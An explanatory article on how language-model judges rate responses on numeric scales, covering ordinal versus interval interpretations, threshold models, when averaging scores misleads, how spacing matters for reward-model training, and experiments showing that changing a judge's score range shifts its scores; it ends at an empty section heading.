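# Rating AI responses from 1 to 10: judge scores as measurements and as regression targets

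## What a judge score is and what it is assumed to measure

Many responses from language models, such as a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation, can't be graded against an answer key, so developers ask a judge to rate them. The judge is usually another language model and sometimes a person, and the rating is usually a whole number from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 5. For example, a judge might give 7 out of 10 to an assistant's explanation of how central banks affect mortgage payments.

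People use a 7 like this in three ways. Some average it with the scores of the assistant's other responses and publish the mean as the assistant's grade. Others compare it with a pass mark, so that a response scoring 7 goes out to the customer and one scoring 6 does not. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calls this a deployment gate. Still others use it to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. They fit the model to many scored responses so that it returns something near 7 for this explanation, then use its predictions to pick the best of several responses or to train another language model.

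In each case the 7 stands in for the quality of the explanation, which nobody observes directly. How safely we can use it this way depends on what we assume about how a judge chooses a score.

### Where judge scores came from

The 1-to-10 prompt became familiar through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and instructed it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 10". The prompt did not describe what a 4 or an 8 looks like. Each assistant received 160 scores, one per turn, and its published grade was their average, which was 8.99 for GPT-4 itself and 7.94 for GPT-3.5.

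Five-point scales were already common in human annotation, and some judge prompts copy them directly. For example, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) had language models rate summaries on four 5-point scales, using a script written for human annotators. It also used the prompt from HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset for training reward models, which has five such scales.

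Judges now do more than grade chat assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences, describes their use as graders in later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and WildBench and as a replacement for reward models in producing training data. *FairJudge* (2026) also describes their use in evaluation and preference-based training. Choi and colleagues add that judges are used to score dialogue systems and image generation.

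### Rubrics, ratings and latent utility

The rubric is the set of written criteria and score descriptions that the judge has to apply. MT-Bench's rubric listed qualities a good response should have but didn't describe what each score meant. Some later judges, such as Prometheus (2023), take an explicit rubric as part of their input.

A judge can apply a rubric through pointwise ratings or pairwise comparisons. In a pointwise rating, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, the judge sees one response and returns a score. In a pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some designs also ask for a degree of preference, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". A comparison cannot record that both responses are bad, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, whereas a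 1-to-10 scale lets the judge put both near the bottom. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten assistants to 4,950 for a hundred. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

Latent utility is the unobserved continuous quality that a score supposedly reflects, which we can only infer from ratings or comparisons. The concept rests on a substantial assumption that the goodness of a response lies along a single line. An explanation can be accurate and dull, or lively and slightly wrong, and when a rubric requires one number, the judge has to weigh these qualities against each other by some unstated rule. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, which combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. Both accounts of a score described below rely on the single-line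 assumption.

Reward model training also uses utilities. A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and a response into one number. Most developers fit that number to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their utilities. The alternative is to fit it to ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models of both kinds. The usual method for ratings is squared-error regression, which minimizes the average squared difference between the predicted and observed scores.

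### Order and distance

The vocabulary for asking what a 7 means comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing anything. On an ordinal scale only the order carries meaning. His classic example is the hardness of minerals, where any other set of numbers in the same order would do as well. On an interval scale equal differences between numbers mean equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature is the standard case: one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying and adding a constant, and equal steps stay equal. Stevens offered a quick test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares its values, it is not even an interval scale. Take two assistants with two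 scores each, 7 and 7 for the first, 10 and 3 for the second. The first has the higher mean, 7 against 6.5. Squaring every score leaves all the responses in the same order, yet the means become 49 and 54.5 and the second assistant is ahead. A comparison of means therefore draws on the distances between scores, which a purely ordinal scale does not supply. (Whether that should stop anyone from averaging is a long dispute, in which Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, take the side against Stevens.)

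### The continuous account: utility plus noise

The simplest account of where a 7 comes from makes judge scores an interval scale by assumption:

score = u + e

Here u is the latent utility of the response, expressed in points on the judge's scale, and e is noise, which is everything other than quality that moves the score. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same judge may give the same explanation a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. The noise is assumed to average zero. A point is then worth the same amount of utility anywhere on the scale, the mean of many ratings approaches u, and the difference between two means estimates the difference between two utilities. Squared-error regression suits this account because it also uses distances between scores.

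The equation can easily include more terms, such as severity, a rater's general tendency to score low or high regardless of the response's quality. A judge who is one point stricter than the rest gives every response one point less. *CyclicJudge* (2026) builds on this form, with separate terms for the test scenario, the particular response the assistant happened to generate, and the judge's offset. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) splits the variance of repeated scores into variation between questions, which it treats as real differences in quality, and variation within a question, which it treats as noise from the judge. It also reports an intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how closely raters or repeated ratings agree on the scores themselves, not only on the ranking. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. If two judges rank every response the same way but one always scores two points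 lower, their ICC is below 1.

Real scores do not fit the equation neatly, for two reasons. Judges mostly return whole numbers, so e has to include the rounding error. The scale also ends at 10, so a response with a utility of 9.8 cannot receive an 11, and its noise skews downwards and no longer averages to zero. Neither problem matters much in the middle of a fine-grained scale, but the upper limit can matter near the top.

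### The threshold model: bands and cut points

The rival account keeps utility and noise but drops the idea that the judge reports their sum. Choi and colleagues derive it in steps. First, the judge's impression of the response, call it z, equals u + e, as before. Next, a row of cut points divides the range of possible impressions into bands, one band for each score. A 1-to-10 scale needs nine cut points, t₁ up to t₉, in increasing order. An impression below t₁ gives a score of 1, an impression between t₁ and t₂ gives a 2, and so on up to 10 for anything above t₉. The score is therefore at most k exactly when z is no higher than tₖ, which is to say when the noise e is no larger than tₖ − u. Hence

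P(score at most k) = F(tₖ − u)

where P stands for probability, k is any score from 1 to 9, u is the latent utility of the response, tₖ is the cut point between k and k + 1, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise: F(x) is the probability that the noise comes out at x or less. A better response has a larger u, which makes tₖ − u smaller and a low score less likely. The probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values, F(tₖ − u) − F(tₖ₋₁ − u), with t₀ at minus infinity and t₁₀ at plus infinity. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the two usual choices of F, the logistic curve and the normal curve. In practice they are nearly interchangeable. The "impression" is a device of the model, and nothing in the formula requires that anyone could find such a number inside a neural network.

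The cut points need not be evenly spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give the example of an opinion survey in which respondents see "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" as close together, but "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree" as far apart. Similarly, a judge might move between 6 and 7 on small differences in quality but give a 10 only to exceptional responses.

An invented judge illustrates the effect. Its noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit of utility. The cut points between adjacent scores from 5 to 10 are at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the bands widen towards the top. The table shows the rounded chance of each score for four responses of different utility.

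| Score | Band of impressions | u = 1.5 | u = 2.5 | u = 5.5 | u = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or lower | below 0 | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 24% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 to 2 | 38% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 to 4 | 30% | 62% | 7% | 1% |
| 9 | 4 to 7 | 1% | 7% | 87% | 69% |
| 10 | above 7 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| Expected score | | 6.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

The last row is the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Improving a response by one unit of utility raises its expected score by about three quarters of a point when the improvement is from 1.5 to 2.5, but by less than a third of a point when it is from 5.5 to 6.5. A response in the middle of the 6 band must improve by one unit to reach the middle of the 7 band. A response in the middle of the 9 band must improve by one and a half units to reach even the edge of the 10 band,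 where the judge would give it a 10 only half the time. For this judge, the one-point steps from 6 to 7 and from 9 to 10 therefore represent different amounts of quality. Another judge could have narrow bands at the top and wide ones in the middle.

A stricter judge has cut points that are all higher by the same amount, so every response needs more utility to earn a given score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a closely related model with separate quantities for the quality of a summary, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of each transition from one score to the next. Separating severity from the spacing of the cut points is useful because two judges can be equally strict overall and still differ in how much utility a response needs to get a 10.

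The model also doesn't require an analyst to assign numerical values to the ordered categories, as Agresti (1999) notes. The paper describes the categories as a continuous response divided into intervals. If the model holds for ten categories, it also holds, with the same effects, after an analyst merges 9 and 10.

The two accounts nearly agree when the cut points are evenly spaced, the noise is not tiny compared with the bands, and the responses are well away from 1 and 10. Under these conditions, the threshold model's expected score rises almost linearly with utility, so "utility plus noise" is a good description. The accounts differ in the spacing of the cut points and the behaviour at the ends of the scale, both of which can vary between judges and between rubrics.

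The threshold model also makes an assumption, because ratings do not fix the unit of utility. Choi and colleagues note that one can shift or stretch all the utilities and cut points together, adjust the noise to match, and get exactly the same predictions. In the invented example, the unit was the spread of the noise, so comparing the lower and upper bands made sense only because that spread was the same for mediocre and excellent responses. If the judge were instead more consistent about excellent responses, the 9 band would look wide because the noise there is small, and ratings alone could not distinguish this from a wider band with constant noise.

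## Deciding what the scores must support

Developers often choose a prompt and a scale before deciding what the scores are for. Deciding the use first works better, because a decision may depend on only some properties of the scores. Picking the best response depends on their order. A pass mark also requires a 7 to mean about the same quality whichever prompt, judge or week it comes from. Comparing averages requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in quality, as on an interval scale.

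| Use of the scores | What the scores must carry | Changes that do no harm | Changes that can spoil the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | Order within that prompt | Any relabelling that keeps the order; a judge who is harsh on that prompt | Ties or swaps among the leading responses |
| Pass mark or pass rate | A stable level at the pass mark | Stretching the scale above or below the mark | A stricter judge |
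| Ranking assistants by average score | Spacing | Adding the same points to every assistant's score on a prompt | Stretching one part of the scale |
| Reporting the size of an improvement | Spacing | Adding a constant to all scores | Stretching one part of the scale |
| Training a model to maximize expected reward | Spacing, in most practical settings | Adding the same points to every response to a prompt | Stretching one part of the scale |

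Picking the best response to a prompt is the least demanding use of the scores. A judge may score legal questions harshly and poems leniently, and the difference in quality between an 8 and a 9 may be huge, without affecting which response ranks first. But the judge must separate the leading candidates. If four of eight responses tie for the top score, the choice among them is random.

A pass rate is the share of responses that score at or above a pass mark. If the pass mark is 7, it doesn't matter how much better a 9 is than an 8. But if a new version of the judge model lowers every score by one point, responses that used to score 7 now fail, even though the ranking hasn't changed. Agreement with people on ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge passes the right responses, and studies that measure agreement on both ranking and level find gaps between the two.

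Comparing assistants by their average scores requires that a one-point gap represent the same difference in quality anywhere on the scale. If one judge scores every assistant on the same prompts, it doesn't matter whether the judge is harsher on some prompts than on others, because any points it adds or subtracts on a prompt apply equally to all the assistants and cancel from the difference between their means. If different judges grade different assistants, a given score must also represent the same quality from each judge.

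### How relabelling reverses an average

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same two prompts. A scores 5 and 9, for a mean of 7.0, and B scores 6 and 7, for a mean of 6.5. If we relabel the 5 as a 2, the order of the four scores stays the same, but A's mean drops to 5.5, below B's.

The relabelling doesn't change the results of the other uses. Under both sets of labels, someone picking the better response to each prompt chooses B's for the first and A's for the second, and with a pass mark of 6, A passes once and B passes twice.

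A small formula shows where the average gets its extra information. Let v₁ to v₁₀ be the numbers attached to the ten categories, and let S(k) be the share of an assistant's responses that land in category k or higher. Then

mean score = v₁ + the sum, over k from 2 to 10, of (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) × S(k)

An assistant's mean score is the lowest value on the scale plus the size of each step above it, multiplied by the share of responses that reach that step. All of B's responses reach 6, but only half of A's do. Half of each assistant's responses reach 7, and half of A's reach 8 and 9, while none of B's do. A's lead is therefore half the distance from 7 to 9, minus half the distance from 5 to 6. With ordinary numbering, those distances are 2 and 1, so A wins by half a point. The relabelling increases the second distance to 4, so A loses by one point.

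By naming A the winner, the developer therefore assumes that the distance from 7 to 9 is greater than the distance from 5 to 6. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the order of the scores.

### False alarms, misses and inversions

Psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly over Likert ratings, which ask people to choose from a few ordered categories, such as "disagree" to "agree". Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the category labels as quantities, as a t test or an ordinary regression does. They showed that this can produce false alarms (an apparent difference where none exists), misses (no apparent difference where one exists) and inversions (the group with the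 lower true mean appears to have the higher one). In one of their examples, which uses star ratings for two films, a t test and a threshold model favour different films.

An invented example with two assistants shows how such errors arise even when the cut points are evenly spaced. The judge rounds its impression of a response to the nearest whole number, except that anything above 9.5 gets a 10. Impressions of each assistant's responses follow a normal curve. The steady assistant has a mean utility of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The erratic assistant has a standard deviation of 2, and the table shows results for three different values of its mean utility.

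| Mean utility, erratic | Mean utility, steady | Mean score, erratic | Mean score, steady | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.5 | False alarm |
| 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Miss |
| 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.5 | Inversion |

The top of the scale limits how much the erratic assistant's best responses can raise its average, but its worst responses still lower it fully. Scoring more responses only makes the estimates of these misleading averages more precise. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal ratings of the same thing, such as separate scores for clarity and accuracy, does not reduce the problem. They also warn that no analysis that treats the labels as quantities can reliably detect these errors. They recommend the ordered-probit model, a threshold model with normally distributed noise. This model also relies on an assumption, because the "true" means are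 means on a scale where the noise is normal.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* makes the same criticism of AI leaderboards, which it says routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data. It states that this "produces systematic inversions in estimated effects" which more data cannot fix. The table confirms that more data cannot fix them, but the claim that they are systematic goes further than the evidence. The paper takes the point from Liddell and Kruschke, who showed that inversions can happen. Its own estimates from MT-Bench concern other faults in the judge, such as favouring longer responses and models from the judge's own provider. It is still an open question how many places on a real leaderboard would change because of averaging alone.

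### What an average assumes about preferences

Even with perfect spacing, the assistant with the higher average score may not be the better one. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examine this problem using utility theory, which deals with choices between uncertain outcomes. They treat a text generator as a lottery over the texts it might produce. Ranking generators by mean rating captures a person's preferences only if that person values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this holds exactly when the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. For any three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, mixing the same third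 lottery into both sides of a comparison must not change which side the person prefers.

Under the theorem's definition of spacing, a 7 lies halfway between a 5 and a 9 if the user would be equally happy with an assistant that always earns a 7 and one that earns a 5 half the time and a 9 the other half. Many people would accept that trade for brainstorming, but far fewer would for medical advice, where a 5 might mean that the assistant left out a dangerous drug interaction. Judge prompts like MT-Bench's don't mention such trades, so there is little reason to expect the judge's scores to be spaced this way.

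Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also give a case where the condition about mixtures fails. A company may prefer one chatbot to another as long as neither produces offensive text. If both gain the same small chance of producing it, the company can use neither and no longer has a preference, even though the chatbot it preferred still has the higher average utility.

Rounding can also cause a reversal. Suppose a rater perceives equal intervals but rounds utility up to the next whole number. System X produces texts with utilities of 3.0 and 4.0, which are rated 3 and 4. System Y's texts have utilities of 2.1 and 4.1, and are rated 3 and 5. X has the higher mean utility, 3.5 against 3.1, but Y has the higher mean rating, 4.0 against 3.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that, in general, the preference reverses when rounding raises the worse system's average more than the better system's, by a margin larger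 than the gap in utility between them. Since rounding up adds less than a point, this can only happen when the two systems' average utilities are within a point of each other, as they are for many neighbours on a leaderboard. The effect is smaller with a noisy judge, because the same response sometimes gets the next lower rating and the rounding partly averages out.

Pooling scores from several raters also requires them to agree on what the best and worst possible outcomes are and give them the same numbers. Otherwise, on a 100-point scale, one person might use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Reference translations can supply such anchors in machine translation, but according to the paper, nothing can for story writing, where good answers differ so widely.

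Its experiment offers some support, but less than the theory does. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. They rated each story from 1 to 5 and also estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. The researchers expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, the humans would beat the smallest model, and the humans would tie with the largest. The percentage estimates matched all five expectations, but the mean ratings matched only two. The mean ratings still rose with every increase in model size, though two of the three gaps were too small to be significant. They contradicted expectations only in the comparison of humans with the largest model, which scored 0.39 points higher. Because the workers rated single stories but estimated percentages for whole systems,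 the experiment can't separate the effect of unequal spacing from the effects of other differences between the methods.

### The defence of the mean

The most famous reply to Stevens is a humorous story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, in which a retired professor sells numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that all the numbers in the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one random draw in a hundred, whatever the shape of the distribution, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that shirt numbers only identify players and can't be added. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers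 came from.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give what seems to me the right answer.

The statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The average is a good measure of how far someone has biased a machine towards low numbers. Lord's critics add that he conceded the main point a year later, when he recommended methods that use only the order for drawing an unambiguous conclusion about a property that one can only put in order.

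The same distinction applies to judges. A developer who wants to know whether the judge has become stricter since an update can score the same responses again and compare the two means. Lord's statistician is right in this case because the question is about the scores. But whether this month's assistant is better than last month's is a question about the responses, so it matters where the numbers came from.

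A more practical defence is that t tests and related methods are robust. Studies going back to the 1930s have found that they remain reliable when the data are skewed or come from Likert scales, and defenders conclude that researchers can use them without fear of a wrong answer. This is a fair reply to the worry that significance tests malfunction on whole-number scores, but it doesn't answer Liddell and Kruschke. In the false alarm above, the mean scores really do differ, 8.9 against 9.5, so even a flawless test would detect a difference, and the mistake is to infer from it that the utilities differ too.

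Labovitz tested how much the spacing between ranked categories matters, using occupational prestige and suicide as the example. A computer generated 18 random sets of numbers for the categories, all in the right order, and the results under different sets correlated so closely that Labovitz called the error negligible. This is reassuring about broad relationships across many cases, but less so about close comparisons. In the relabelling example, the four original scores correlate at 0.93 with the relabelled ones, but the winner still changes.

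Even when averaging gets the direction of a difference right, it can waste data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted threshold models to human ratings of generated text and used them to simulate experiments with a known difference between two systems. A threshold analysis always detected the difference more often than one that treated the ratings as interval data, and it did about as well with 50 items as the interval analysis did with 100. The comparison somewhat favoured the threshold model, because a model of the same kind had generated the data.

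### When the order of two averages is safe

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends comparing whole distributions before comparing means. One assistant stochastically dominates another if its share of responses at or above each score is never smaller than the other's, and is larger for at least one score. By the formula above, the dominant assistant then has the higher mean under every numbering that keeps the scores in order. If each assistant has the larger share at some scores, some order-preserving numbering will reverse which one has the higher mean.

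In their invented survey, Marines and college students report how often they feel sad. In one version, wherever the scale from "never" to "always" is divided, a larger share of students than Marines falls on the sadder side, so comparing the means is fair. In the other, the students again have the higher mean, but 30% of the Marines answer "always", against 20% of the students. The mean hides the fact that many Marines are never sad and many are always sad.

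We can also ask how uneven the spacing would have to be to change the winner. In the second survey, the step from "often" to "always" would have to be nearly ten times as large as each of the others. Few people would believe that, so the order of the means is fairly secure even though the shares cross. In the example of A and B, the step from 5 to 6 only has to be more than twice as large as the steps above 7, which is quite believable if a 5 means the response contains a factual error.

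An assistant can dominate another on scores and still have lower mean utility, because responses in the same category can differ in utility. If the erratic assistant has a mean utility of 10.0 and the steady one 9.8, the steady assistant now earns more 10s (73% against 60%) and more scores of 9 or above, so it dominates. The erratic assistant's advantage comes entirely from differences among responses that the judge can only score as 10. When many responses reach the top score, harder prompts or a more demanding top category will help more than any reanalysis of the scores.

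The defenders are therefore right about large gaps between assistants whose scores are similarly spread and well away from the ends of the scale. The critics are right about close contests, assistants that differ in consistency, and scores crowded near the top. They are also right about the size of differences, because dominance can establish that one assistant scores higher, but a claim that it improved twice as much as another still depends on the spacing between scores.

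### Whether a reward model needs only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs to preserve the order of rewards but not the size of the differences between them. If r is the true reward of a response and h is any strictly increasing function, a model that returns h(r) ranks every pair of responses as r does. Sun et al. call this order consistency and consider it sufficient for optimizing responses, for example by sampling several and choosing among them.

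The argument is sound for best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, because the response with the highest r also has the highest h(r). The argument also requires the right order across different prompts, which selection doesn't need because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

The experiments cover only this use. In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether a response would win its comparison. Each reward model picked from 500 responses per prompt, and an existing open-source reward model both labeled the preferences and graded the picks. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry performed better when fewer than 10% of the preference labels were wrong. The researchers did not try PPO,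 a common reinforcement learning algorithm, because every run would have required fine-tuning a separate language model.

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize expected reward, which is an average over prompts and over the responses a model might give. The argument still holds in an ideal case. If a model could adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately, without penalty and with unlimited training, it would get the highest average by always giving the top-scoring response, and relabelling doesn't change which response scores highest.

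The spacing between scores matters in practice because real training falls short of the ideal. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving its response to one can worsen its response to another. Suppose training can produce assistant A, with rewards of 5 and 9 on two prompts, or assistant B, with 6 and 7, but no model that gets both the 6 and the 9. Maximizing the average reward selects A, but changing the 5 to a 2 makes it select B.

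Developers also stop training early. Suppose three equally likely responses to one prompt have rewards of 6, 7 and 9. A basic policy-gradient update, which PPO builds on, makes responses with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. The average is 7.3, so the response with reward 7 becomes less likely. If the 6 were relabeled as a 3, the average would drop to 6.3 and the same response would become more likely. With unlimited training, the model would converge on the response with reward 9 in both cases.

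Developers commonly also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β), where p₀ is the response's starting probability, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and two responses start out equally likely, rewards of 9 and 7 lead to odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the better one. Changing the 9 to an 8 keeps the responses in the same order but lowers the odds to about 2.7 to 1, so training produces a different model.

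A reward model that only gets the order of responses right is good enough for selection but not, in general, for training. Squared-error regression on ratings takes the spacing between responses from the judge's numbers, even when the cut points between ratings are uneven. Bradley-Terry models infer the spacing from comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and under certain assumptions, such a model recovers the true reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect comparisons of averages. One assumption is that the noise in annotators' judgments follows the same logistic curve for every pair. The score gap between two responses then reflects how consistently annotators prefer one to the other, so a trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half of them miss.

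## Choosing the range and the number of points

Once a developer knows what the scores are for, they choose the lowest and highest scores the judge may give and, separately, how many different scores it may give in that range. A judge that scores from 0 to 5 in tenths has 51 possible scores, while one that scores from 0 to 10 in whole numbers has only 11.

If a judge worked like a thermometer, the range would make no difference. We could convert a score from any range to a common scale of 0 to 100:

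normalized score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A response that gets 4 on a 0-to-5 scale would then get 8 on a 0-to-10 scale, because both normalize to 80. Developers rely on this when they compare results from different scales or convert a pass mark of 4 out of 5 into 8 out of 10.

### Changing only the range

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this assumption with thirteen ranges, eight benchmarks and seventeen judges. Their prompt asked the judge to assess an answer's correctness, completeness and quality and return a single number between a stated minimum and maximum. They changed only those two numbers, keeping the question, answer, criteria and wording fixed.

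The main judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Six of the benchmarks have 2,284 responses in total. On these, 14.2% of the judge's scores differed by more than 10 normalized points from its score for the same response on a 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The table breaks down the 14.2% by range, using the paper's counts. It also shows mean normalized scores on MATH-500 (maths problems), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and WritingBench (writing tasks), which is not one of the six.

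| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Mean, MATH-500 | Mean, Arena-Hard | Mean, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | reference | 86.5 | 97.4 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 86.8 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| 0 to 50 | 10% | 87.2 | 94.8 | 87.1 |
| 0 to 100 | 11% | 87.8 | 93.3 | 85.9 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10% | 87.4 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 16% | 85.7 | 94.9 | 86.0 |
| 3 to 15 | 16% | 85.8 | 94.3 | 85.6 |
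| −5 to 5 | 11% | 87.2 | 97.6 | 91.4 |
| −5 to 2 | 14% | 88.2 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 15% | 89.1 | 94.9 | 89.5 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16% | 88.3 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19% | 85.2 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24% | 85.4 | 89.9 | 79.9 |

The headline figure includes ranges that few people would choose. For ordinary ranges, from 0 to 10, 50, 100 or 1000, about 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

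But small changes in scores can matter too. Between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales, only 6.2% of the Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points, yet the mean fell by 4.1. This may be because many responses that got 5 out of 5 on the first scale got 9 out of 10 on the second. Each would then drop by exactly 10 points, from 100 to 90, which is too little to count as a disagreement but enough to fail a pass mark of 95%.

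Kim and colleagues also report that scores on tasks requiring more judgment were more sensitive to the range. On four such benchmarks, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points across all twelve alternative ranges, compared with 11.8% on four benchmarks with checkable answers. But Arena-Hard, which has no answer key, was more stable than the science, programming and competition maths benchmarks. The least stable benchmark was IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions.

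Some of this movement may be rerun noise, the variation in scores when a model rates the same response again on the same range. Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. But language models do not always give the same output even at temperature zero, as Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Likert or Not*. Kim and colleagues don't report scoring the same responses twice on the same range, so the noise can't be subtracted. The differences between ranges are therefore better evidence than the 14.2% that the range affects scores. Rerun noise would not explain why 24% of scores moved on one range and 10% on another, or why the Arena-Hard mean fell by 7.5 points on the range from 0.74 to 1.48.

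GPT-5-mini had also written the responses it scored in this experiment. It gave 78.9% of them the maximum on the 0-to-5 scale, so the results mostly describe how a judge scores responses near the top of the scale. In a further test, GPT-5-mini scored responses from eight models on six of the ranges. The order of the eight models was the same on every range, for both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. This was a fairly easy test, because the models' Arena-Hard means ran from 42.3 to 96.4 on the 0-to-5 scale.

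The gap sizes were less stable. GPT-4o-mini led Gemma-3-12B on Arena-Hard by 2.0 points on the 0-to-5 scale, 1.3 points on the range from 0.74 to 1.48 and 4.4 points on the range from −2.35 to 7.85. Changing the range could therefore more than triple the reported lead without changing the winner.

### Favoured numbers near the top

A follow-up experiment suggests that some ranges cause so much trouble because the judge favors round numbers. On a range from 6 to 7, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 7.0 in 77.9% of cases. When Kim and colleagues moved the range up to 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was still 7.0, in 58.5% of cases. A score of 7.0 then normalizes to 100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / 1.0 = 80, so a response that would earn full marks on the 0-to-5 scale can lose 20 points because the judge gave 7.0 instead of 7.2.

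On average across the six benchmarks, 81.5% of scores on this range differed by more than 10 points from the scores on a 0-to-100 scale, the reference for the follow-up. The rate for the range from 3.7 to 4.7 was 59.2%. The most common score on that range was 4.6, which normalizes to 90. A drop from 100 to 90 is exactly 10 points and shouldn't count as more than 10, but standard computer arithmetic makes the difference very slightly larger, which may have inflated the 59.2% rate.

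An awkward maximum doesn't always cause this problem. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.0 instead of the maximum, but 2.0 normalizes to about 95, so only 12.1% of scores on that range moved by more than 10 points. The effect depends on how far the favoured number is from the maximum, relative to the width of the range. A tenth of a point equals 13.5 normalized points on a range 0.74 wide, but only 0.7 on a range 15 wide. Accordingly, the share of scores that moved fell from 16.0% to 9.6% when the range was widened from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74.

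In terms of the threshold model, the judge's cut points do not stretch in proportion to the range, although the normalization formula assumes they do. Kim and colleagues show where the scores cluster but acknowledge that they don't know what inside the models causes this.

They also tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. In the other, they told the judge to give the maximum to "a fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum to a completely incorrect one and intermediate values to partially correct ones. The table shows the share of scores on the range from 6.2 to 7.2 that differed from the 0-to-5 reference by more than 10 points.

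| Benchmark | Range only | List of permitted scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65% | 25% | 3% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 84% | 67% | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 94% | 81% | 29% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93% | 83% | 54% |
| Arena-Hard (user requests) | 97% | 94% | 72% |

Explaining the maximum helped more on every benchmark, though it helped much less with open-ended requests than with maths. This makes sense, since a maths solution can be fully correct, whereas a judge can nearly always imagine a better travel plan. Kim and colleagues tried these prompts only on three unusual ranges, so their results don't establish how much the instruction would help on a 0-to-10 scale. But it adds only one sentence to the prompt and gives the judge information that the range alone doesn't.

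### Differences between judges

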